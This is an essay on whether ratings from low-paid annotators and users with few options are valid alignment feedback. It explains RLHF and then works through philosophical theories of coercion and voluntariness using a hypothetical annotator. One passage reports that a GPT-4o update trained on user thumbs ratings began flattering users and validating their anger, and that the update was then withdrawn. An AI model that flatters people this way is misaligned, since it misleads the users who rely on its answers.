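# When approval from people with few alternatives counts as valid feedback for AI alignment

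## How human approval shapes AI systems, and what it is asked to do

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions and values. Much of it relies on approval, which here means any rating, stated preference or agreement that developers use to shape an AI system. Companies pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and ask new users to accept terms that let the company train on their conversations.

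Many of the people who give this approval cannot easily withhold it. An annotator, a person paid to rate, compare or label AI outputs, may have no other work that pays as well. Annotators often deal only with a vendor, the outsourcing company or platform between them and the AI developer. A user may depend on one service and have to accept its terms or stop using it. Whether such approval should guide how an AI behaves is partly an old question about consent and partly a newer one about data. Both questions depend on what the approval is supposed to do, which is easiest to see from how it enters training.

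### From a comparison to a trained model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. This makes it fluent but gives it no particular tendency to follow instructions or avoid harm. To add that tendency, developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a scoring model to human ratings, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

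InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. They ranked four to nine answers for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons. It used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

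The fitting rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two responses and $r$ is the score, then the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An option that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. The fitting procedure adjusts $r$ until these probabilities match the annotators' recorded choices as closely as possible.

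In the last step the language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward whatever raises

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the same model before this step, and $\beta$ is a small constant. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for drifting too far from $\pi_0$. Without it, training tends to produce text that scores well but that no annotator would like.

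Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that choosing one response over another leaves no record of the reason. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. An annotator who puts accuracy first will choose a different reply from one who puts calming the user first, but the data include only their choices. Motives also go unrecorded, so a comparison made from conviction and one made to keep a job enter the first formula as the same kind of pair.

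### Users' clicks and accepted terms

Users also supply ratings. OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one way to teach models to apply the company's written principles. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that April added these ratings as a reward signal, alongside signals for things like correctness and safety. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model had started to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI suspected that several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback had amplified the shift in the model's behavior.

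The third source, acceptance of terms of use, gives developers access to training material, but nobody fits a reward model to it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, states that the company may train on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Where the control is an opt-out, a person who never opens the settings page counts as having agreed. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published for its model Claude Opus 5, describes chats as available for training if the user allows it or reports feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. Clicking one of those buttons therefore both rates an answer and makes the conversation available for training.

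In 2022, OpenAI did more to get users' informed consent than add a line to a contract. Ouyang and colleagues took their customer prompts from a test interface that alerted people, each time they switched to an InstructGPT model, that their prompts could be used to train later models. They excluded data from customers' live products, explaining that informed consent was easier to get through the test interface.

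### What still depends on people in 2026

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two alternatives now used alongside human comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and an AI judge scores each response against it.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers replaced crowdworkers' judgments about harm with those of a model guided by written principles, but they still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness. They also started from a model that had already learned from human ratings.

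AI developers still use a substantial amount of human feedback. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback where no automatic check exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the later stages of training aim to instill the values in "Claude's constitution", a written statement of how the model should behave. It also reports that Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions data created by vendors and experienced professionals. Neither company's training summary gives the share of the training signal that comes from people, so outsiders can establish that annotators, user ratings and accepted terms still contribute to these systems, but not how much each contributes.

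### Three roles for an annotator

Developers seldom explain what they want from an annotator's judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper from the University of Toronto, distinguishes three things they might want. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what should happen when a designer disagrees with a rating.

Annotators whose role is extension are meant to answer as the designers would, because the designers lack the time to judge every case themselves. A designer who disagrees with a rating therefore has no reason to hesitate before overruling it.

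When approval serves as evidence, a rating is independent testimony about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive. That gives the designer a reason to reconsider, though better information can outweigh the rating.

If annotators act as an authority, their ratings count because of who gave them, so the designer has reason to comply even while disagreeing. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature" that settles a question without having to find the correct answer, but adds that no individual annotator has this authority just by being an annotator.

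Coyne sorts several well-known papers by these roles and places InstructGPT under extension. The main evidence is Ouyang and colleagues' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", together with a hiring test that had a soft cutoff at 75 percent agreement with the researchers' own labels. The classification fairly describes the design, but other details in the paper complicate it. The quoted statement is the second item in a list of influences. The first is the labelers' own preferences, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as shaped by the instructions and by the setting of a paid job. The cutoff also applied only to hiring, not to keeping the work, and it may have mattered little. A separate group of labelers, whom OpenAI did not screen, preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate and agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened team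 did (77 percent against 73). Both groups came through the same vendors, so this comparison doesn't show what people outside that pool would prefer.

Coyne's main example is Anthropic's first large RLHF study. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They selected workers mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, did not filter them by agreement, and found afterward that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63 percent of the time. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. But when they selected workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data. They left the words open to interpretation partly for convenience, since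 their stated aim was to test a training technique, not to find out what harmlessness is.

Both papers describe practice in 2022 and don't show how either company treats annotators now. For authority, Coyne turns to jury learning, a method that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published the same year. In this method, the person who deploys a system for detecting toxic comments chooses which groups of annotators decide its verdicts, and in what proportions.

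These roles cannot always be combined. Coyne calls a blend of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because a developer that removes annotators for disagreeing with it destroys the independence their authority would depend on. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from finding the truth. The exception is when designers want annotators to apply their own judgment of what is harmful, since following the designers' wishes then means giving independent evidence.

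Annotators often cannot tell which role they have. OpenAI instructed them to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but they could reasonably judge this by company policy, personal conviction or local custom. Coyne also warns of a confusion that benefits developers, in which a developer trains annotators to reproduce its own judgment and then presents its system as the product of independent human judgment. Responsibility for the system's behavior then appears to shift to people who never had a say in it.

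### Three senses of "valid"

These roles concern what a developer has reason to do with a rating once it exists. The word "valid" covers both this question and whether the developer was entitled to obtain the rating. It has three senses that need separating.

Approval is valid as permission if the person's agreement makes it permissible to use their work or data. It is valid as evidence if we can learn from the rating what the person prefers or judges to be true. It is valid as authority if developers have a reason to follow the rating because of who gave it, even when they disagree with it.

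The last two follow Coyne's roles. Permission matters in every role, because every annotator gives up time and labor under some agreement. In the extension role, permission is the only one of the three at stake. The developer is not trying to learn the annotator's preferences or proposing to defer to them, and a rating that departs from the designers' view is a mistake. But the terms under which the annotator works can still be morally wrong. When OpenAI surveyed its labelers, 17 of the 19 who answered agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed. Those answers are themselves a form of approval, though, given to the company that was paying them.

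A single rating can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a well-paid annotator with plenty of other offers clicks at random through the last hour of a shift, the annotator's permission is valid but the ratings are worthless as evidence. A user's angry, sincere thumbs-down is good evidence of what that user thought, but a developer who trains on it without any agreement to do so has no permission. A member of a representative panel might vote for a compromise that she personally dislikes, and her vote could have the authority to bind the developer while being weak evidence of her preferences.

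For approval to count as evidence, it must also be clear what it is evidence of. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Those choices show what pleased readers who did not check the links, but they are a poor guide to accuracy. Clicking "I agree" to terms of use is the extreme case, since it can give permission but gives a developer no information about how its model should answer a question.

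### An example: one annotator, three arrangements

To keep these apart, suppose Ruth compares chatbot answers for a vendor that sells the comparisons to an AI developer. She earns $3 an hour, and the next-best work she can find pays $1.50. She knows both figures, and nobody has lied to her about the job.

In variant 1, the rater's pay is low, but she can rate freely. The vendor does not check her choices against anything, she earns the same whichever answer she prefers, and if she quits she collects what she has earned. The only pressure on her is that leaving would halve her income. That affects whether she takes the job but gives her no reason to choose one answer over another, so the doubt it raises is mainly about permission.

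In variant 2, the vendor mixes in tasks with a reference answer, which the client or vendor has fixed in advance. Ruth does not know which tasks these are, and she loses access to the work if she disagrees with too many of the reference answers. The $1.50 difference now depends on her answers. If her role is extension, this is ordinary quality control, since her job is to match the designers' judgment. If the developer wants her own view, the same rule gives her a reason to hide it whenever she suspects the reference answer differs.

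In variant 3, raters can judge answers as freely as in variant 1, but the vendor keeps the earned pay of anyone who leaves. Suppose Ruth has worked 40 hours since her last payment. Quitting would cost her $120, as much as she would earn in 80 hours of the other work. She can prefer any answer she likes, so her comparisons may be sincere, but she stays at least partly because the vendor is holding money that already belongs to her. The developer receives the ratings but has not threatened anyone.

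## The view that scarce alternatives leave an agreement valid

On an influential view in moral philosophy, Ruth's agreement to rate answers for $3 an hour is valid as permission unless someone threatened or deceived her to get it. Her lack of better work does not make it invalid. If the vendor had lied about the pay, she would not have agreed to the job she actually got. If it had threatened her, it would have gotten her agreement by proposing to wrong her. A shortage of jobs is part of the circumstances in which she decides, and everyone decides in some circumstances. The philosophers who developed this view were not writing about AI, so using it to judge annotators' agreements applies it to a new case.

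In *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018), the philosopher Michael Garnett shows the appeal of this view by comparing two pharmacists, each of whom takes $50 from a patient who urgently needs a medicine. One runs a private business and charges a reasonable price. The other receives public money to dispense the medicine for free and demands the $50 as a bribe. Both patients have little choice but to pay, yet only the one who paid the bribe can justifiably ask for the money back, because that patient already had a right to the medicine.

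If a lack of alternatives alone invalidated agreements, an honest pharmacist could never validly sell medicine to anyone who urgently needed it. Such a rule would also hurt the people it should protect, because the worse their alternatives, the less able they would be to sell their labor or borrow money on terms that others could rely on.

### How Nozick separates threats from offers

Most modern work on the subject starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a person P coerces a person Q out of doing A if and only if:

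1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to this claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

A robber who says "your money or your life" meets all six conditions, where A is keeping the money. But an ordinary job proposal seems to meet them too, if A is turning the job down. The vendor wants Ruth to accept and tells her that she won't be paid if she refuses, and she accepts partly to avoid going without pay. Scott Anderson makes a similar objection in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. He argues that a bookseller who "threatens" to keep a book unless the buyer pays more may satisfy everything Nozick requires of a coercer.

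Nozick therefore needs to separate threats from offers, and does so with a baseline, the situation with which we compare a proposal. Write $b$ for how well off Ruth is at the baseline, $v_r$ for how well off she will be if she refuses, and $v_a$ for how well off she will be if she accepts. Any effective proposal makes $v_a$ greater than $v_r$. It is a threat if

$$v_r < b$$

and otherwise an offer. The robber's victim normally keeps both her money and her life, so refusing leaves her below the baseline. If Ruth refuses the vendor, she earns $1.50 an hour elsewhere, just as she would have if the vendor had never approached her.

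This is why, on Nozick's approach, scarcity does not turn an offer into a threat. Suppose Ruth's other work paid 50 cents an hour instead of $1.50. The gap between $v_a$ and $v_r$ would grow from $1.50 to $2.50, giving her a stronger reason to accept. But $v_r$ and $b$ would both fall by a dollar, so refusing would still leave her no worse off than the baseline. This conclusion depends on the baseline being whatever she would have had without the vendor.

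### Three baselines for one rescue

That assumption is harder to defend when someone is already in trouble. Suppose a boater finds a drowning swimmer and says he will rescue him for $10,000 and otherwise leave. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university handout on the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, uses a case like this to show how baselines can conflict.

A statistical baseline is what would normally happen. If nobody else is near, the swimmer will drown anyway, so the proposal is an offer. On a lake where boaters routinely rescue people for free, the same proposal would be a threat.

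A moral baseline is what ought to happen. If the boater has a duty to rescue the swimmer for free, leaving makes the swimmer worse off than he ought to be, so the boater's proposal is a threat. If the boater has no such duty, the proposal is an offer.

Harry Frankfurt proposed a subtraction baseline, which is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. The swimmer would have drowned, so the boater's proposal again looks like an offer. But *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), another handout from the same course, explains that refusing to help counts as a threat when the other person depends on the proposer, needs the help to avoid serious harm, and faces an unfair price. If $10,000 is an unfair price for the rescue, the boater's proposal is a threat on Frankfurt's account too.

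The statistical baseline has the most obvious defect, which is that a long practice of abuse can turn the abuser's later demands into offers. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. Because the beating is routine, the proposal counts as an offer, though the slave clearly acts under threat. The opposite problem arises when someone has been generous. If a vendor that used to pay $3 cuts its rate to $2, an annotator is worse off than she would normally have been, so the cut counts as a threat. Frankfurt considers a merchant who raises prices and answers that the merchant is only making a poorer offer.

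When the statistical and moral baselines diverge, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so the proposal is a threat. Wertheimer, in his 1987 book *Coercion*, relied more directly on morality. He allowed different baselines for different purposes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, his analysis requires a moral baseline for deciding when coercion is wrongful or reduces responsibility.

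Under Wertheimer's test, an agreement is coerced only if the proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Having few alternatives affects whether Ruth has a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show that the vendor has threatened her rights. Without such a threat, Wertheimer would not count her agreement as coerced.

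Ruth's case is less clear under Frankfurt's exception. If her other work does not cover food and rent, and $3 is an unfair price for her labor, she may depend on the vendor as the swimmer depends on the boater. So whether scarcity matters depends partly on which of these accounts is right.

### Two arguments from what an offer does

Defenders can also point out that an offer adds an option without removing any. Before the vendor arrived, Ruth could do the other work for $1.50. Now she can do that or rate answers for $3. If she was free to decide before, it would be odd if gaining an option made her unable to agree to anything.

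Wertheimer and Miller (2008), in *Payment for research participation*, take this position about medical research. They argue that offering people payment never coerces them, though it may sometimes be an undue inducement, usually meaning an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgment of the risks. The low pay in Ruth's case makes undue inducement less of a concern. Other philosophers reply that some wage offers are coercive, especially when the employer has blocked better ones.

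The other argument concerns deals that benefit both sides but divide the benefit unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from mutually beneficial exploitation. Suppose Ruth's work is worth $8 an hour to the vendor after other costs. Any wage between $1.50 and $8 then leaves both better off than no deal. At $3, Ruth gets $1.50 of the $6.50 gain and the vendor gets $5.

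That split may look unfair, but Wertheimer's work on exploitation raised a problem for anyone who calls the deal wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. The vendor does nothing wrong if it never hires Ruth.
2. Hiring her at $3 is better for both of them than not hiring her, and harms nobody else.
3. Ruth prefers to be hired and agrees to it.
4. If doing nothing is permissible, then doing something that is better for everyone affected, with their agreement, is permissible too.

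Hiring Ruth at $3 is therefore permissible. Anyone who rejects this conclusion but accepts the other premises has to say that the vendor would behave better by leaving her with $1.50.

The fourth premise is open to challenge, because a person who is free not to deal with others can still have duties to them if she does. A landlord may leave an apartment empty, but if she rents it out, she must not charge tenants more because of their race. She cannot defend the higher rent by pointing out that the tenant would rather pay it than have no apartment. A vendor might likewise have a duty to pay fairly if it hires at all.

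This is a good reason to doubt that every mutually beneficial deal is permissible, but a much weaker reason to think Ruth's agreement is invalid. The vendor should pay Ruth more if it underpays her, but if she never validly agreed, it had no permission to use her work at all. Simply ending the arrangement would leave her with half her income.

### Whether the moral baseline assumes its answer

In *Coercion*, an entry for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Kiener reports the objection that accounts of coercion that rely on a moral baseline are circular and reverse the order of explanation. We want to know whether an agreement is wrongful because one side coerced the other. If we must know that the proposal was wrongful before we can call it coercion, calling it coercion gives us no further reason to condemn it.

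We can avoid the circle when we can establish people's rights without mentioning coercion. The bribed pharmacist's patient has a right to free medicine because of public rules that existed before the demand. Likewise, a worker has a right to her wages because she has done the work. In these cases the moral baseline helps because we can use a right we already accept to judge an agreement we were unsure about.

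A moral baseline helps less when the right itself is in dispute. Suppose two people disagree about whether vendors must pay at least $5 an hour. Whether they also disagree about Ruth's agreement being coerced depends on the kind of duty they have in mind. If the vendor must pay $5 to anyone it hires but need not hire anyone, refusing the job leaves Ruth no worse off than she has a right to be, so the $3 wage wrongs her without being a threat. The vendor's proposal to withhold work unless she accepts $3 is a threat only if it has a duty to give her the job at $5. Few people think that a private company has this duty to a particular stranger, so moral baselines tend to favor employers even among people who think wages are too low.

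Garnett accepts a moral baseline for deciding when an agreement binds, but objects that it does not capture everything people mean by "coercion". In his example, a person in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, to a buyer who did not cause the poverty. The seller has no right to the buyer's money, so the buyer threatens nothing, yet many people feel that the seller is coerced. Garnett's explanation is that "coercion" can refer either to a wrong that invalidates an agreement or to a way in which someone's life goes badly because she is subject to another person's will. On this account, a poor annotator's agreement may be valid even though her dependence is bad for her and others have a reason to change that dependence.

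### Hale's challenge: property rules as coercion

The claim that an offer takes no options away assumes that nobody had taken them away earlier. The American legal scholar Robert Hale attacked this assumption decades before Nozick wrote. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) argued that the law coerces a person without property "into wage-work under penalty of starvation." He must eat, but the law forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else or to grow his own on land he does not own. He could make goods to sell, but that requires equipment, and its owners set the terms. He therefore has to work for someone who has money.

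Hale did not conclude that employment contracts are invalid, and he insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. He argued that workers also coerce employers by threatening to withhold their labor, and that incomes depend on how much each side can hurt the other by walking away. If a union or the state took control of a factory from its owner, the constraint would remain, but different people would impose it.

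Hale's argument implies that Ruth's $1.50 alternative is partly a product of law. Different rules on land, wages or unemployment benefits would give her a different one. Using her present alternatives as the baseline therefore means taking the current rules for granted.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski replied to Hale in a 2026 article in the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*. In his summary of the article, *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), he points out that Hale's reasoning applies equally to the right to control one's own body. The law also stops a dying patient from taking a healthy person's kidney without consent. By Hale's logic, someone who declines to donate is coercing the patient, which looks absurd.

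Hale could accept this result, since for him coercion need not be wrong. But he would then need another test to separate a robbery from an ordinary purchase, and the validity of an agreement would depend on that test. The kidney case shows that Hale's concept of coercion cannot by itself determine which agreements are valid, but it does not refute his point that law shapes people's alternatives.

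Zwolinski also rejects the claim that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition. He proposes accepting that property rules coerce and treating how much the coercion matters as a question of degree. It matters little in a competitive market with a decent safety net, where people have alternatives, their vital interests are secure, and no single party holds much power. It matters more in a company town or under monopsony, where one buyer dominates the labor market.

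This reply concedes a good deal in Ruth's case. Nozick's defender can judge her agreement without asking how many other vendors are hiring or whether $1.50 an hour covers her food, but those facts matter in Zwolinski's framework. The framework sets no threshold for how much coercion invalidates an agreement, so it cannot replace a test of validity.

Hale's argument also challenges a qualification in Wertheimer's view. As Garnett notes, Wertheimer thought that a hard choice could be coercive in a morally important way only if injustice lay behind it. That requirement does not exclude Ruth's choice if unjust rules produced her poor options. Wertheimer accepted that such a choice can be a reason to improve the chooser's circumstances, but invalidating her agreement with the vendor would normally also require connecting the injustice to the vendor. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a handout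 on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, attributes this distinction to him. Poverty is usually only the background to someone's consent, but it can undermine that consent if the other party wrongfully caused it. For example, a company that pollutes a neighborhood cannot rely on the consent of homeowners who then sell to it to escape the danger.

### Ruth's three arrangements

In variant 1, where Ruth rates freely and keeps what she earns if she quits, her agreement is valid on this view. The vendor's proposal would not leave her with less than she could earn without it or less than she has a right to. For Nozick and Wertheimer, neither her poverty nor the low wage is a threat. Someone could still object that $3 is unfair, or apply Frankfurt's exception if she cannot live on her other earnings.

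Variant 3, where the vendor keeps the earned pay of anyone who leaves, fails. Ruth has a right to the $120, so losing it would put her below the moral baseline. It would also put her below the subtraction baseline, because without the vendor she could have earned $60 in the same 40 hours, and if she leaves now she will have earned nothing. Wertheimer would also ask whether she has a reasonable way out. She would have one if a quick, cheap court could recover her money. Otherwise, leaving means losing pay that would take her 80 hours to earn elsewhere.

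Her agreement to keep working is not valid, though her original agreement may have been if she knew the rule and could reject it. This conclusion also depends on the money already being hers. If the contract had validly promised a single payment after 100 hours, she would not yet have a right to $120 at hour 40, and someone defending the vendor could call the arrangement a harsh offer.

Under Nozick's sixth condition, a colleague who enjoys the job and would stay anyway is not coerced, even though the vendor holds her pay too. Frankfurt's standard is stricter, since he reserves "coercion" for threats that arouse a desire the victim cannot resist. If Ruth calmly works out that she cannot afford to lose $120, he would call her situation duress rather than coercion. But Frankfurt was mainly asking when people stop being responsible for what they do, and a person can be responsible for a choice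 that the vendor had no right to extract. The developer, not the vendor, finally uses the ratings, which raises a separate question about pressure from third parties.

In Variant 2, Ruth loses access to the work if she disagrees with too many reference answers. Whether her agreement is valid depends on whether she is entitled to disagree without penalty. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" with one who threatens to fire an employee for refusing sex. Only the first demands something that is part of the job. If Ruth's role is extension, matching the reference answers is one of her duties, and the vendor may stop giving work to someone who does it badly.

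If the vendor told her to rate as she saw fit and promised not to penalize honest disagreement, cutting her off for disagreeing would break that promise, so the proposal is a threat on the moral baseline. If the vendor never meant to keep the promise, it also deceived her. The vendor cannot excuse itself by showing that vendors routinely drop annotators who disagree, any more than the slave owner can by pointing to the daily beatings. If annotators cannot tell which role they have, there may be no agreed entitlement to set the baseline.

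## The view that a choice without an acceptable alternative is not voluntary

For Nozick, whether Ruth's agreement is voluntary does not depend on whether she could live on the $1.50 an hour she would earn elsewhere. Several other philosophers think this can matter. They hold that people with bad enough alternatives do not choose voluntarily, or are not fully free, even if nobody has threatened them or violated their rights. These philosophers were writing about markets and freedom in general, so this report is again applying their views to annotators' agreements.

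Nozick discussed a worker who must take a job or starve because other people already have the better positions. He held that the worker still chooses voluntarily if those others "each acted voluntarily and within their rights" (quoted in Zimmerman, 1981, *Coercive Wage Offers*). The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that, by the same reasoning, nobody forces a justly convicted prisoner to stay in prison, because the guards act within their rights. Yet the prisoner plainly has to stay. Cohen concluded that we can show that someone has no real choice without first deciding whether anyone wronged them.

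### Olsaretti's test

Serena Olsaretti developed this idea most fully. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), she argues that some choices are non-voluntary even though nobody coerced the chooser. She defines a choice as non-voluntary, or forced, exactly when the person makes it "because there is no acceptable alternative to it" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*). Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard.

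Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells Olsaretti's central example. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave but stays because she would die on the way. She is free to leave, since nobody prevents her, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city with a fence she cannot cross, so she is not free to leave. She stays voluntarily, because she likes the city and would stay anyway.

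Critics find it odd that Daisy can be forced when nobody forces her. De Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, complains that in Olsaretti's scheme forcing happens "without anyone having to do any forcing". But people do talk this way, as when they say that a storm forced sailors to throw their cargo overboard.

Olsaretti's standard is objective because a person's tastes should not determine whether she acts voluntarily. Someone who considers champagne the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily at a party. Olsaretti does not fully define an unacceptable alternative, but Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, reports that having to give up food, water or shelter would make an alternative unacceptable. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) also uses theories of human need to work out what people must have before they can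 refuse a deal. It begins with Milo Minderbinder, the mess officer in *Catch-22*, who professes to believe in free choice but charges soldiers their entire pay for food when their only alternative is to starve.

The chooser's beliefs and motives matter too. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens a safe because she wrongly believes that a robber's gun is loaded. She could safely refuse but doesn't know that, so she acts non-voluntarily. Another manager, Grace, wrongly believes that the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, although the robber would shoot her if she refused.

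Colburn also holds that an option is unacceptable only if it involves a loss so serious that we could not reasonably expect someone to bear it. An option is not unacceptable just because another is much better, so the vendor paying twice as much does not by itself make Ruth's alternative unacceptable. Colburn counts only harm to the chooser or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. Otherwise, someone who saves a drowning baby because it would be wrong to walk past would act non-voluntarily. In *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, Olsaretti rejects this last restriction and argues that the moral character of the options can also matter.

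### Raz and Cohen on options in a life and in a group

Joseph Raz was concerned with whole lives more than single choices. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. One of his examples of someone without adequate options is a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live, who can make only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later. Another is a woman on an island with a dangerous animal that hunts her constantly, so that everything she does is an attempt to survive and any mistake could kill her.

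Raz holds that an adequate range of options includes both small choices and lasting ones, with enough variety for a person to use different abilities. This standard is largely objective and more demanding than subsistence. An annotator who spends every waking hour earning the rent may not have such a range, but we can't infer from this which of her agreements, if any, is invalid.

In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom", Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Any one of them can use it to leave, but the door will then shut permanently on the rest. Each person is free to leave as long as nobody else tries to, but the ten are not free to leave together. Cohen thought workers could be in this position. A worker might escape wage labor by opening a small shop, which Cohen accepted as a real alternative, but the economy has no room for every worker to do so. According to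 an encyclopedia entry also titled *Coercive Wage Offers*, he held that workers could be collectively unfree even if there were more ways out than workers trying to take them.

Cohen's test is objective, since it depends on how many people could take the alternative at once. Suppose Ruth's city has 1,000 annotators and 50 better jobs that any of them could get. Ruth may be able to refuse the vendor's terms, but the vendor cannot conclude that all of its annotators could.

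### Zimmerman's coercive wage offers

David Zimmerman defended the stronger claim that some wage offers coerce the workers who accept them. He rejected moral baselines because he thought that coercion is wrong for undermining freedom, whatever rights people have. According to the encyclopedia entry, he held that an employer's wage offer can be coercive if:

1. there is another situation that workers would strongly prefer to the one they were in before the offer, and it is technologically and economically feasible; and
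2. employers prevent workers from having it.

Alexander's *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* describes Zimmerman's main example. A and B own the only two factories on an island. A kidnaps Q from the mainland, where Q could get a much better job, and Q must now work for A or B or starve. A's job offer is coercive because A took away the better option. B's offer may be exploitative, but it isn't coercive. Q would starve without a job in either case, so for Zimmerman a lack of alternatives doesn't make an offer coercive unless the person making the offer helped cause that lack.

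Zimmerman's standard depends on what workers want. They must strongly prefer the missing alternative, though they need not be close to starving. Zimmerman admits that he cannot say exactly how strong the preference must be. He is unsure, for example, whether someone who pays $199 to keep ink off a $200 blazer was coerced.

Alexander objects that if preventing a preferred alternative made an offer coercive, every job offer would be coercive. A university that offers a teacher $10,000 a week to teach also prevents the teacher from writing checks on its bank account, which the teacher would prefer. Zimmerman would not count this as the relevant kind of prevention, but Alexander argues that Zimmerman then needs a way to distinguish preventing an alternative from merely failing to provide it. If Zimmerman relies on who has a right to the money, he is back to a moral test of coercion.

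Zimmerman could instead compare Ruth's situation with what she would have had without the vendor. Alexander thinks this leads to strange results when people compete for land and other natural resources, but it handles simpler cases well. Suppose the vendor had persuaded a rival that pays $5 an hour not to hire the vendor's annotators. Without the vendor, Ruth could have had the $5 job, so the vendor's $3 offer would be coercive.

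### The club owner and the surgery patient

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, argues from two cases that a lack of voluntariness does not explain why some pressure invalidates consent. In *Boycott*, a customer asks to enter a nightclub's VIP area and threatens to stop coming if the owner refuses. Losing the customer would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In *Slander*, the customer instead threatens to spread false rumors that would cost the club the same amount. The club is in serious financial trouble, so the owner gives in both times. She is equally hard pressed in both cases, but her consent is valid only in *Boycott*. Dougherty concludes that the difference lies in the moral features of her situation, apparently in whether the threat is legitimate.

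Dougherty uses "voluntary" narrowly, for features of a person's own agency, whereas Olsaretti also considers how good the alternatives are. But *Slander* and *Boycott* create a problem for anyone who uses Olsaretti's definition to test consent. If the owner could lose $1,000 and still meet her basic needs, she acts voluntarily in both cases, yet her consent in *Slander* is invalid. If the loss would leave her homeless, she acts non-voluntarily in both, yet her consent in *Boycott* seems valid. Changing the threshold for an acceptable alternative cannot separate the cases, because the owner has the same amount to lose in each.

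A lack of options therefore cannot fully explain why consent is invalid, though it could be part of the explanation. Dougherty deliberately leaves open whether social conditions can invalidate consent, and suggests asking which of those conditions the person has a legitimate complaint against.

Medicine provides another counterexample. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation only because she will die without it. She has no acceptable alternative, so her choice is non-voluntary by Olsaretti's definition. If valid consent had to be voluntary in this sense, the surgeon would have no valid consent to operate. In *Voluntary Consent*, Kiener (2023) avoids this result by defining voluntariness in terms of whether the person receiving consent exercises illegitimate control, rather than the patient's options.

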